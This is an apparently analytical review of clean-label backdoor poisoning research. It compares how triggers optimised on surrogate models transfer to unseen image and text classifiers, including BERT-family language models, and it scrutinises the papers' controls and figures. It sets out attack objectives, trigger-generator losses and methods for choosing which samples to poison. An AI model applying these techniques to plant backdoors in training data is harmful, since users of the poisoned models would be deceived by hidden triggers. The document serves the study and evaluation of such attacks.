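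The peak at five rounds is less certain than it looks in the table. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with three shorter trigger calculations, and the order changed. With 150 steps, the ASR was 90.60% after one round and 90.51% after fifteen, but only 77.17% after five. Averaged over all four lengths, it was 78.4% with no training on birds and between 85.2% and 92.0% with training, depending on the number of rounds. This is fairly good evidence that some target-class training helps, but the best amount is unclear.

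The main result, a rate of 97.36%, is the highest from 20 combinations of settings, each tested on a victim model. The lowest rate was 70.63%. An attacker who could not train a victim model would have to guess the settings or take them from the paper.

The experiment does not measure a transfer gap for data because it has no surrogate trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes for comparison. Such a surrogate might or might not have done better than 97.36%.

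### The "inward-pointing" explanation

Zeng and colleagues attribute the trigger's transfer between models to its direction. The trigger makes a model more confident about images already in the target class, so they describe it as pointing towards the inside of the class. An ordinary adversarial perturbation instead moves an image across the nearest class boundary, which may differ between networks. They argue that the inward direction depends mainly on where the target-class images cluster and less on the boundaries around them. Two networks trained on similar target-class images should therefore respond to the same trigger, whatever their architecture.

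The paper does not directly test this hypothesis. In a linear classifier, the same direction, the weight vector w, moves a bird deeper into its class and a truck across the boundary. Any difference between the two kinds of pattern must therefore come from the curved boundaries of deep networks. A direct test would compare the trigger with a second pattern of the same strength, computed to make the surrogate classify trucks and ships as birds, and measure which transfers better.

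The result without any target-class training is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. A network trained only on Tiny-ImageNet has no trained output for the CIFAR-10 class "bird", and the preprint does not specify which output was used instead. The surrogate had not learned where that class lies, but the trigger still reached 85.88%. The geese and penguins in Tiny-ImageNet might account for this, or a strong pattern built from general visual features may be easy for a victim to learn even if it has little to do with birds.

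The linear model does provide one reason why a trigger that resembles the target class would carry over. A training step on an ordinary, unaltered bird x changes a victim's response to the pattern by

η(1 − p) x·δ.

If the pattern resembles something that bird photographs have in common, x·δ tends to be larger for birds than for other images, and training on the thousands of clean birds makes the victim respond to the pattern. This could happen in any architecture trained on those birds. It could also happen in a victim trained without poisons, in which case part of the 97.36% would not be due to a backdoor.

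### The missing test on clean victims

The preprint does not describe testing the tripled trigger on a clean model. Besides the 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, it lists 0.00% on PubFig and 0.13% on Tiny-ImageNet, but does not specify the trigger or its strength.

These figures are close to what a clean model would score on images with no trigger. The clean CIFAR-10 model was 95.59% accurate, so if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would classify about 0.49% of the images in each non-bird class as birds. The same calculation gives 0.18% for Tiny-ImageNet, where the clean model was 64.82% accurate. The listed rates may therefore be ordinary mistakes on untriggered images, but they would also fit a trigger that has no effect on a clean network, so they do not settle the question.

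In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained the WideResNet-16-1 both with and without poisons. They could have run the control on the clean network, but they listed its ASR as not applicable. They also report that magnification raises the success rate but do not give the rate at the original strength, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 97.36% depends on tripling the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues offer further evidence from a defence that repeatedly reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the model to ignore it. On a model poisoned with the optimised trigger, the reconstructed patterns began to show recognisable features of the classes before the trigger had stopped working, and accuracy on clean images fell. They infer that the trigger is as durable as the natural features of the target class. The observation fits their explanation, but the same result would be expected if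 clean networks already responded to the trigger, because removing what the model learned from the poisoned images would leave that response in place.

The trigger was easier to find in the training images than in the model. Its colours change abruptly between neighbouring pixels, unlike in most of a natural photograph, and a detector that looks for such changes caught every image with the unmodified trigger.

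Zeng and colleagues' physical demonstration avoids the problem of magnification. They left the trigger at its original strength because a camera cannot preserve exact pixel values. They computed an 8×8-pixel version designed to tolerate rotation and changes of colour and position, and added it to 50 of the Tiny-ImageNet bullfrogs. For comparison, they trained one network on bullfrogs with a white square and another on bullfrogs with a square of random noise. When a phone screen displayed each network's own trigger in front of a camera, only the network trained with the optimised trigger changed its prediction to "bullfrog". The result is a video without a success rate, and the demonstration did not test the optimised square on a clean network.

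## 2021–2026: trigger generators, sample selection and wider transfer tests

Zeng and colleagues use a single pattern as the trigger, and the attack works if the victim model learns to respond to it. Other attacks published from 2021 onwards use the surrogate differently, such as to train a network that generates triggers or to select the training images most worth poisoning. Researchers also began to test transfer on transformers, text, and training sets enlarged with generated images.

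### Universal perturbations as triggers

Lederer and colleagues also compute a single pattern, but for one pair of classes. Their trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a fixed pattern that makes a trained network misclassify most of the images that carry it. To turn trucks into birds, the attacker trains a surrogate F on clean data and solves

minimise Σ L(F(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

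where t is the label "bird" and the sum runs over truck photographs x. In *NARCISSUS*, the same sum runs over bird photographs, so that trigger strengthens a correct answer, whereas this one has to cause an error. The attacker therefore needs images of the source class as well as the target class, which the assumed access to the victim's training set provides.

Lederer and colleagues first added their trigger pattern to 500 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of the target class, at a strength of 16/255. When surrogate and victim shared an architecture, the mean attack success rate over 24 random pairs of classes was 82.43% on ResNet-18, 94.11% on MobileNetV2 and 96.30% on VGG11. On MNIST, the attack did far worse than average on some pairs of digits. They suspect that the natural features of those digits are so easy to learn that the network can classify them without the trigger.

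The full attack, Silent Killer, adds the gradient matching of Sleeper Agent. Each poison starts as a bird image with the trigger added, and the attacker then adjusts each one separately within the same bound. This raised the ASR to 90.65% on ResNet-18 and about 98.5% on the other two networks. The CIFAR-10 trigger has the same bound at test time as in training, so these rates don't come from magnifying it. On MNIST, with 600 poisons and a looser bound of 64/255, the mean ASR rose from 78.72% to 97.03%.

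Lederer and colleagues tested gradient matching with an 8×8-pixel patch whose colours were either arbitrary or optimised on the surrogate. Optimising the colours raised the attack success rate from 57.42% to 95.92% on ResNet-18, from 25.25% to 97.35% on VGG11 and from 15.00% to 41.68% on MobileNetV2. Neither version retrained the surrogate, a step Souri and colleagues had found important.

They then tested the full-image trigger on every pairing of the three architectures, using a single surrogate each time.

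| Victim | ResNet-18 surrogate | VGG11 surrogate | MobileNetV2 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.65% | 76.97% | 32.44% |
| VGG11 | 81.60% | 98.51% | 77.53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.92% | 95.56% | 98.52% |

With the victim held fixed, the transfer gaps range from 3 to 58 points and average about 20, compared with 28 to 44 points for Sleeper Agent with a single surrogate. Lederer and colleagues write that their attack consistently does better than Sleeper Agent, but the table has one exception. Against a ResNet-18 victim, their attack reached 32.44% with a MobileNetV2 surrogate, while Sleeper Agent reached 57.47% with a single VGG11 and 63.11% with an ensemble.

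Lederer and colleagues noticed that gradient matching tends to succeed where the universal perturbation was already strong, and that their optimised patch was weak on MobileNetV2. That can't fully explain the 32.44%, because the full-image trigger from the same surrogate reached 98.52% on the surrogate's own architecture and 77.53% on VGG11.

Two features of the experiment may make the attack look more effective than it is. The victims' clean accuracy was 82–86%, about ten points below that of the victims in *NARCISSUS*. A network that has not fully learned the natural features is more likely to rely on a trigger. The results for mixed pairs also lack a clean-victim control, although Lederer and colleagues plotted one in their test of different poison counts.

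A single preliminary test on larger images used ten ImageNet classes and one source–target pair. With 185 poisoned images and a ResNet-18 victim model, the attack success rate was 76%.

### Networks that make triggers

Ning, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Poison*, start from an ordinary, visible trigger picture and train a network to disguise it as noise. If x is the picture, N(x) is the disguised version and φ gives the features from the first five layers of a pretrained ResNet-18, the training minimises the average of

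|0.35 φ(N(x)) − φ(x)|.

The difference is zero when the noise produces the original picture's features at 1/0.35, or about 2.9, times their strength. The result looks like noise to a person, but the early layers of a network respond to it as they would to an exaggerated copy of the trigger. Ning and colleagues used early layers because they tend to detect similar features in different networks, which should help the trigger work on networks other than the one used to make it. The attacker needs a public network and some target-class images, but no data from other classes.

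The attacker blends the noise with target-class photographs in equal parts. In a test on ten ImageNet classes with 500 training images each, 25 poisons gave an ASR of 94.3% and 50 gave 97.2%. In a second test, on images from web pages divided into advertisements and everything else, ten poisons gave 96.4%. *Invisible Poison* lists both 25 and ten poisons as a ratio of 0.5%, but the first is a share of the whole training set and the second is a share of the target class.

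The drawback is a large change to each image. An equal mixture can move a pixel by up to half its range, about eight times the 16/255 allowed in most of the attacks above. The ASR also fell below 9% when Ning and colleagues displayed triggered images on a monitor and photographed them.

The experiments had one safeguard against mistaking an adversarial pattern for a backdoor. The noise is computed without reference to any target class, and the ImageNet rates average ten runs with randomly chosen targets. Even if the noise pushed every image into one class of a clean network, that class would be the target in only about one run in ten. Most of the 94.3% must therefore come from the poisons. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture, but the main results give one rate per dataset and budget rather than per architecture, so they can't be used to calculate a transfer gap.

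The disguised trigger in *Invisible Poison* is the same for every poisoned image. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *COMBAT*, instead train a generator g that makes a different faint pattern for each image. In its simplest form, the triggered image is

G(x) = x + η g(x),

where η is the perturbation bound. The attacker trains the generator to minimise a weighted sum of three terms over the training images:

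L(f(G(x)), c) + λ₁ ‖η g(x)‖₂ + λ₂ L(h(G(x)), y).

Here f is the surrogate, c is the target class, h is a classifier trained only on clean data and y is the image's correct label. The first term rewards patterns that make the surrogate predict the target class, and the second keeps the patterns small. The third penalises patterns that make the clean classifier mislabel the image.

Huynh and colleagues added the third term because the generator drifted towards ordinary adversarial noise without it. This in effect built the clean-victim control into the trigger's design. They expect a pattern that does not disturb h to leave other clean networks undisturbed too, since networks tend to respond similarly to adversarial noise.

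The surrogate f can't be a fixed, clean network, because the generator's triggers must not change a clean network's predictions and so could never change those of f. The attacker therefore alternates between updating the generator against the current surrogate and training the surrogate on data poisoned by the current generator, just as the victim will later train on poisoned data. Sleeper Agent periodically retrains its surrogate for a similar purpose, but here the retraining happens throughout the optimisation.

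This takes much more data than *NARCISSUS*. The attacker needs labelled images of every class, and the main experiments poison 5% of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, that is 2,500 images, or half of the target class, compared with 25 in the *NARCISSUS* example. With a bound of 10/255, the ASR was 97.73% on CIFAR-10, 83.78% on ten ImageNet classes and 99.84% on an eight-class task made from celebrity photographs. The surrogate and the clean classifier shared the victim's architecture, a form of ResNet-18, so these rates do not measure transfer to an unfamiliar architecture.

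### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker who already has a trigger can also use a surrogate to choose which images to poison, as in Sleeper Agent. *Wicked Oddities* studies this choice separately from the trigger. Its attacker supplies the images for one class, as a regional contributor to a plant database might, and has no data from the other classes. The triggers are fixed patterns made without a model, so only the choice of images has to transfer to the victim model.

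One method uses a pretrained network as the surrogate and needs no training. The network turns each target-class image x into a list of features z. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature lists, and the score of an image is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the class:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ [1 − cos(z, zᵢ)].

Suppose an ordinary bird photograph has cosine similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 with its three nearest neighbours, which gives it a score of 0.15. A bird photographed from an odd angle, with similarities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, scores 0.55. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, assuming that a victim model will also have difficulty learning unusual members of the class.

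The other method trains a surrogate on the target class together with out-of-distribution images, here from Tiny-ImageNet, and picks the target-class images with the highest loss. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, which is 1% of the training set and 10% of the target class. The pretrained network was a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled images. The trained surrogate was a ResNet-18 that treated all out-of-distribution images as a single class.

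| Victim | Trigger | Random choice | Pretrained ResNet-50 | Trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Small patch | 45.01% | 91.68% | 80.75% |
| ResNet-18 | Blended cartoon | 37.55% | 52.90% | 57.29% |
| ResNet-18 | Sine-wave stripes | 60.54% | 80.59% | 79.07% |
| VGG19 | Small patch | 78.39% | 82.60% | 81.01% |
| VGG19 | Blended cartoon | 23.84% | 42.23% | 40.58% |
| VGG19 | Sine-wave stripes | 45.54% | 70.23% | 72.35% |

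For the cartoon and stripe triggers, selection helped at least as much on VGG19 as on ResNet-18, although both surrogates were residual networks. The patch trigger gained little on VGG19, where poisoning random images already gave an ASR of 78.39%. Selection also helped the optimised *NARCISSUS* trigger. With 25 poisoned images, the ASR was 13.06% when the images were easy, 56.16% when they were chosen at random and 89.65% when they were hard.

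An earlier workshop paper, *Clean-label Backdoor Attacks by Selectively Poisoning with Limited Information from Target Class* (2023), uses the same idea and reports 91% for the stripes with a "10% poisoning ratio". *Wicked Oddities* reports 80.59% with 10% of the target class poisoned. The workshop paper's abstract does not define its ratio, so the two figures may be for different poisoning budgets.

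Access to data from the other classes added little. *Wicked Oddities* includes a comparison with an older method that trains its surrogate on all of CIFAR-10. That method had success rates of 87.62% with the patch, 58.20% with the cartoon and 80.76% with the stripes. The comparison lists 66.45% for the pretrained network with the cartoon, but elsewhere the paper gives that rate for twice as many poisons. At the matching budget the rate is 52.90%, so the surrogate trained on all classes did better than the pretrained network with the cartoon, worse with the patch and about the same with the stripes.

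Results were weaker on 43 classes of German traffic signs, which look very different from the photographs used to train the surrogates. With 150 poisons, again 10% of the target class, choosing images with the pretrained ResNet-50 raised the stripe trigger's attack success rate (ASR) on ResNet-18 from 48.07% to 57.12%. The patch trigger's ASR stayed below 11% however the attacker chose the images.

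*Wicked Oddities* describes the improvement on traffic signs as consistent, but one version of the trained surrogate sometimes chose worse samples than random selection did. This version kept the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet separate or used a subset of them. Its choices lowered the stripe trigger's success rate on VGG19 from 33.90% to 28.98% and made almost no difference on ResNet-18. A surrogate that merged the outside images into one class raised the success rate on both victim models.

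### Selections carried over to transformers

VGG19 and ResNet-18 are both convolutional, so transfer from a convolutional network to a vision transformer is a stricter test. *Wicked Oddities* runs this test with 500 images chosen with the pretrained ResNet-50. The victim models are a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a DeiT on the traffic signs.

| Victim and dataset | Trigger | Random choice | Chosen by ResNet-50 |
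|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Small patch | 11.26% | 47.20% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Blended cartoon | 23.10% | 38.63% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Sine-wave stripes | 35.55% | 45.00% |
| DeiT, traffic signs | Small patch | 6.66% | 7.49% |
| DeiT, traffic signs | Blended cartoon | 26.90% | 54.66% |
| DeiT, traffic signs | Sine-wave stripes | 31.86% | 38.31% |

Selecting the images raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every row, though by less than one percentage point for the patch on traffic signs. The paper's summary reports a gain of more than 30% for the patch and 10% for the other triggers, which matches only some rows. Even with selection, no ASR exceeded 55%. The transformers were also harder to poison with random images, at least on CIFAR-10, so the low rates don't necessarily mean that the selection transferred poorly.

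*Wicked Oddities* compares pretrained surrogates from different model families while keeping the victim fixed. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and a ResNet-18 victim, a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on labelled images gave attack success rates of 92.14% with the patch, 60.86% with the cartoon and 85.42% with the stripes. A ViT surrogate gave 84.02%, 56.02% and 79.70%, about 5 to 8 points lower.

Network family may not be the cause of even this small loss. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, did slightly better than the ViT with the patch and worse with the other two triggers. All three surrogates did much better than random selection. The attacker needs only a rough ranking of how unusual the images are, and different networks evidently produce rankings that are similar enough. On one CIFAR-10 class, the score from a pretrained network had a correlation of only 0.504 with a difficulty measure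 from networks trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

### Text classifiers

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) applied the same approach to language. The attacker trains a surrogate on the victim's whole training set, which is a stronger assumption than in *Wicked Oddities*. The attacker then adds the trigger to the target-class texts to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability of belonging to that class. The surrogate misclassifies most of these texts. The triggers were an inserted sentence, an odd inserted word, a biblical style and a particular sentence structure.

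The poisons made up 2% of the training set. With BERT as the surrogate, this selection raised the ASR from 42.2% to 67.7%, averaged over four victim models, three datasets and the four triggers. One victim was also BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, and two others, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, are variants of it. The fourth was a small LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, which Kirci and Gursoy trained from scratch.

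In the transfer test, each model in turn was the surrogate, and the trigger was an inserted sentence. The results below are for IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, where 2% is 450 reviews.

| Victim | Random choice | LSTM surrogate | BERT surrogate | RoBERTa surrogate | DistilBERT surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 13.0% | 15.7% | 16.0% | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| BERT | 10.0% | 44.0% | 62.0% | 84.7% | 72.3% |
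| RoBERTa | 5.7% | 5.0% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 91.0% |
| DistilBERT | 12.3% | 55.0% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 78.0% |

With only two classes, every misclassified triggered review counts as a successful attack. The clean RoBERTa misclassified about 7% of ordinary reviews and the clean LSTM about 14%, so the attack success rates under random selection are close to what these two models would score with no backdoor.

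Among the three transformers, reviews selected using a different model worked slightly better on average (81%) than reviews selected using the victim's own architecture (75%). Against a BERT victim, BERT's selections were the least effective of the three. However, these models are closely related, so the result is more like a transfer test between two residual networks than one between different architecture families.

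The LSTM surrogate averaged only 35% on the transformers. It still beat random choice by a wide margin on BERT and DistilBERT, and failed completely only on RoBERTa. The mismatch between model families may explain the low average, but the LSTM was also the least accurate of the four models and the only one without pretraining, so its list of difficult reviews may include many that are difficult only for a weak model. The first row of the table supports this second explanation, because the LSTM was the worst surrogate even for an LSTM victim.

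On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, the LSTM surrogate did much better, with an ASR of 81.0% on BERT and 98.0% on DistilBERT. BERT's own selections gave 74.0% on BERT. The LSTM's selections gave 0% on RoBERTa, but that may be a failure of training rather than of transfer. In another SST2 run with the same trigger, RoBERTa also had an ASR of zero, and its accuracy was 49.9%, no better than guessing. Such failed runs also make the average gain from selection less certain, since one of them lowers the average for random selection.

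Kirci and Gursoy recommend any of the three transformers as a surrogate. The IMDB results support that advice, but on SST2 a weak surrogate can sometimes do just as well.

### Generated training images

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* considers a victim who has few photographs and uses a generator based on Stable Diffusion to add four variants of each. The attacker poisons some of the variants. Three of the six datasets had 100 original images per class. Poisoned variants made up 20% of the enlarged target class, so a class of 100 originals would grow to 500 images, about 100 of them poisoned. Without the enlargement, the same rate would give 20 poisons.

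For the older attacks, the experimenters added the trigger to finished pictures, so the generator could not blur or remove it. Any loss of effectiveness must come from the kind of picture that carries the trigger or from the larger training set. The rates below are averages over the six datasets. Where an attack used a surrogate, its architecture matched the victim's.

| Attack | Original images only | With generated images |
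|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch, correct labels | 5.96% | 7.21% |
| Label-consistent | 2.43% | 1.81% |
| Refool (a faint reflection) | 6.04% | 3.84% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.21% | 2.42% |
| *NARCISSUS* | 25.31% | 18.35% |
| COMBAT | 22.70% | 7.86% |

Most of these attacks rarely succeeded even before generated images were added, and the two strongest still failed on most of the datasets. The table therefore provides little evidence of how adding generated images would affect the attacks in a setting where they normally work. Sleeper Agent was at a further disadvantage because its poisons target one source class, but the experimenters counted images from every class.

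The paper's explanation is that generated pictures are too easy to recognise. On a ten-class ImageNet set, a clean network's average confidence in the correct label of triggered target-class images was 0.33 for originals and 0.45 for generated images. In the linear model, higher confidence makes 1 − p smaller, so the model learns less about the trigger. On photographs of pets, though, confidence rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, while COMBAT's ASR fell from 18.08% to 4.40%. The paper also cites a theorem in which higher confidence raises an upper limit on the attack's error, but a higher limit does not necessarily mean the error itself is higher.

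The paper's own attack, InvLBA, alters each picture while Stable Diffusion is generating it. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed code z for the picture, removing noise step by step. At an intermediate step, InvLBA replaces z with (1 + w)z + b, using the same w and b for every picture. The remaining steps turn the altered code into a natural-looking picture. The attacker chooses w and b so that a surrogate, trained in advance and then frozen, assigns the resulting pictures to the target class. The attacker needs the original images of every class and control over the generator.

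When the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 71.74% over the six datasets. The transfer test used a ResNet-18 surrogate and three unseen victim models, including a small vision transformer.

| Dataset (100 images per class) | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset | 98.27% | 74.09% | 76.44% | 84.91% |
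| ImageNet subset, ten classes | 72.44% | 70.33% | 84.22% | 50.00% |
| Celebrity faces, eight classes | 97.56% | 76.33% | 91.11% | 98.19% |

The attack's success rate fell more on the transformer, ViT-Small, than on VGG13, but less than on MobileNetV2. Averaged over the three datasets, it was 89.4% on ResNet-18, 83.9% on VGG13, 77.7% on ViT-Small and 73.6% on MobileNetV2. But the rates on ViT-Small range from 50.00% to 98.19%, and ResNet-18 was the only surrogate tested, so the effect of a mismatched surrogate can't be separated from how easy each victim is to poison.

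InvLBA's objective also lacks the term that Huynh and colleagues added to stop their generator from fooling clean networks. InvLBA optimises w and b directly against a clean surrogate, across images of every class, which is also how one would build a test-time attack. The paper doesn't report the trigger's ASR on clean victim models, so some of the transfer to ViT-Small, perhaps much of it, may not depend on the poisons.

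## Optimised triggers and mislabelled triggers at equal budgets

An attacker can get a victim model to learn a trigger by mislabelling the poisoned images or by improving the trigger. Mislabelling makes even an arbitrary pattern effective because a network learns most from examples it gets wrong, as in the linear model. An optimised trigger requires a surrogate model but works with correct labels. The fairest way to compare the two methods is to let both attackers alter the same number of images.

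### The 2022 comparison

Zeng and colleagues made this comparison on ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. They used wrong labels for the *BadNets* patch and the blended pattern, and correct labels for their own optimised trigger.

| Dataset | Poisons | *BadNets* patch, wrong labels | Blended pattern, wrong labels | *NARCISSUS*, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 88.12% | 77.99% | 97.36% |
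| PubFig | 3 | 0.00% | 30.17% | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.39% | 0.47% | 85.81% |

With correct labels, the patch reached an ASR of only 2.60% on CIFAR-10 and the blend 1.40%. Mislabelling raised these by about 86 and 77 percentage points. The optimised trigger, with correct labels, still beat the mislabelled patch by 9 points. On the other two datasets, mislabelling barely raised the patch's ASR, and the optimised trigger beat the mislabelled patch and blend by 70 to 100 points.

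### Budget, patch and strength

These budgets are very small, so the table shows which attack needs the fewest poisons, not which is strongest when there are many. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports high success rates for both the patch and the blend on a form of ResNet-18 when 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,280 images, is mislabelled. Dirty-label attacks can still work on a dataset with many classes if the attacker has enough poisons.

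The patch's size and position matter too. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of trigger designs, tested mislabelled square patches on Tiny-ImageNet with 0.5% to 2% of the training set poisoned, 10 to 40 times the share that Zeng and colleagues used. In most cases, patches in the corners had an ASR near zero, while patches in the middle worked. The 0.39% in the table above might therefore reflect a poor choice of patch. But the blended pattern, which covers the whole image, reached only 0.47%, so the small budget must be part of the explanation.

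The optimised trigger was also the faintest of the three, measured by the largest change to any pixel. Its largest change was 16/255 in training and 48/255 at test time, compared with 255/255 for the patch and 51/255 for the blend at both stages.

The comparison with the blend looks different if strength means the average change. A blend with ratio 0.2 changes each pixel by 0.2 times the difference between the pattern and the image, which reaches 51/255 only where one is black and the other white. If both vary evenly and independently over the full range, they differ by a third of the range on average, so the average change is 17/255. An optimised trigger with most pixels at the bound, as in the linear model, would change those pixels by about 16/255 in training and 48/255 at test time. On these assumptions, the two triggers were about equally strong in training, but the optimised one was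 nearly three times as strong at test time.

The blend would probably have benefited from the same treatment, as Chen and colleagues' mislabelled noise pattern did. Wu and colleagues found that a network trained on a 10% blend also responds to blends of 20% and 30%, while a network trained on a strong blend responds less readily to a faint one. The 77.99% on CIFAR-10 therefore probably understates how effective the mislabelled blend can be. The patch cannot be strengthened in this way because it already uses the full pixel range.

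### Who ran the baselines

Zeng and colleagues ran the rival attacks themselves, and other papers give very different figures for *BadNets*. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) lists 7% of the training set as the smallest share at which the mislabelled patch exceeds 90% attack success. On CIFAR-10, the paper's default dataset, that would be 3,500 images, or 140 times the 25 with which Zeng and colleagues reached 88.12%. The paper lists a threshold of 0.40% for the label-consistent attack. By these figures, an attack with correct labels would need fewer poisons than one with wrong labels, but Turner and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both found the opposite.

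Both teams were proposing an attack of their own, but *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) proposes a defence, so its researchers had no rival attack to promote. It reports an ASR of 95.03% on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 poisoned images and a public benchmark's default *BadNets* settings. Wu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, list the patch in those settings as a 3×3-pixel white square in the bottom right corner.

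Different patches could explain much of the conflict. In *SoK*, widening a black square from 6% to 8% of the image raised the ASR on a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Triggers called *BadNets* differ greatly in strength, so the 9-point lead on CIFAR-10 could shrink or grow with another patch.

### The same trigger with both kinds of label

Keeping the trigger fixed and changing only the label is a cleaner way to measure the value of relabelling. Zeng and colleagues did this with Smooth, a trigger from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Smooth is a universal adversarial perturbation, filtered to remove abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They poisoned 0.8% of CIFAR-10 (400 images) and applied the same filter to a version of the *NARCISSUS* trigger.

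| Trigger | Labels | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Correct | 12.71% | 94.70% |
| Smooth | Wrong | 90.13% | 95.10% |
| Filtered *NARCISSUS* | Correct | 90.30% | 93.16% |

The last two rows are effectively tied on ASR, though the clean-label attack lowered clean accuracy by about two more points. Smooth also comes from a trained network, so the result does not compare an optimised trigger with one made without a model. It does show that optimisation alone is not enough, because Smooth, which is built to push images out of their own classes, mostly failed with correct labels, while the *NARCISSUS* trigger matched the ASR of the mislabelled Smooth.

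Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on six architectures. They blend a pattern φ into each image,

x′ = (1 − α)x + αφ,

and choose φ to minimise the average distance between the surrogate's features for two triggered images,

E‖F(x′ᵢ) − F(x′ⱼ)‖.

The objective optimises the trigger only so that the surrogate responds similarly to all triggered images, whatever they show, and it includes no target class. If the victim also responds similarly to them, it can learn from a single triggered example how to classify the rest. The attacker then needs very few poisons. Feng and colleagues used 0.01% of the training set, which is five images on CIFAR-10.

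The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. "Same" means that the surrogate and victim share an architecture. "Other" means that their architectures differ but the attacker still knows the type of data. For the last three victims, all transformers, the "Other" surrogate was a ResNet-34.

| Victim | Same, correct labels | Same, wrong labels | Other, correct labels | Other, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
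| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 94.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| VGG13 | 94.3% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ViT | 97.3% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| SimpleViT | 93.8% | 99.4% | 90.3% | 97.4% |
| CCT | 96.2% | 98.5% | 90.2% | 95.4% |

Relabelling added about three points on average, compared with 77 to 86 points for the arbitrary triggers in the 2022 comparison. The benefit may be larger than measured because the rates were already close to 100%, but there is also a plausible reason for the small difference. If the trigger makes a bird and a truck look alike to the network, the bird's natural features no longer explain its label, so the network has to learn from the trigger even when the label is correct, as it does in the label-consistent attack.

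The transfer gap also remained when the labels were wrong. On the three transformers, it averaged 5.2 points with correct labels and 3.8 points with wrong ones. Surrogate mismatch can therefore still weaken a mislabelled trigger designed on a surrogate.

There are reasons to be cautious about some of the figures. The tables list no success rate on clean victims, and a pattern that gathers all triggered images together may also make a clean network assign them to the target class. The clean accuracy of the convolutional victims on Tiny-ImageNet fell by 2.2 to 7.6 points, although only ten of 100,000 images were poisoned. Ten images are unlikely to cause such a drop, so something else probably differed between the clean and poisoned training runs.

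### Mislabelled triggers on different victims

Surrogate mismatch cannot affect a hand-picked trigger, but Chen and colleagues found that the trigger's success can still depend on the victim model. Later studies tested mislabelled triggers on more architectures, and some networks learned a given trigger much more easily than others.

*SoK* used four networks pretrained on other images and retrained mainly their last layers on poisoned data. VGG-19 was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. AlexNet's ASR was close to zero when only its last layer was retrained, as for the other networks, so *SoK* retrained its whole final block. The paper suggests that networks with more capacity can store more patterns, including triggers. But the final blocks of AlexNet and VGG-19 are nearly the same size, and the paper concedes that AlexNet's resistance needs another explanation, perhaps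 the position of its dropout layers, which switch off random units during training.

*BackdoorBench* (2024) compares five attacks on a form of ResNet-18, on VGG-19 and on ConvNeXt, and no single ranking of these architectures holds for every trigger. The blended pattern had a similar ASR on all three networks. The patch was especially effective on VGG-19, while three triggers that vary from image to image were generally weakest there. *BackdoorBench* suggests that residual connections, which carry signals past a layer, amplify a backdoor. VGG-19 has no residual connections, which could explain why the three varying triggers were weaker on it, but not why the patch was so effective.

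Results on transformers depend heavily on the poisoning budget. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, and every attack they tried had a high success rate. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) raised the share of poisoned data to 10% after the *BadNets* patch failed on two smaller vision transformers at 1%. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports lower success at 1%, for a trigger that varies from image to image.

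The type of trigger matters on transformers as well. At 10% poisoning, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* fine-tuned two kinds of transformer for five epochs to get a high ASR with the patch, and for 20 epochs with a trigger that slightly warps the image. In *BadRes* (2022), a blended pattern reached 90.75% on BEiT, a transformer pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images, and the patch did less well. The suggested reason is that this pretraining makes the network less dependent on any one small region, while a blend covers the whole image.

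Most of these transformers began with pretrained weights, whereas researchers usually train convolutional victims from scratch, so architecture is not the only difference. Yang and colleagues reduced that problem by training both kinds from scratch on CIFAR-10. Their trigger uses correct labels and no surrogate, and the transformers still needed more poisons or a stronger trigger at test time. Yang and colleagues also noticed that victims with higher clean accuracy tended to learn the backdoor better. The results for patches in *SoK* only partly fit that pattern. AlexNet was the least accurate and the most resistant, but VGG-19 was easier to backdoor than ResNet-152 even though its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about four points lower.

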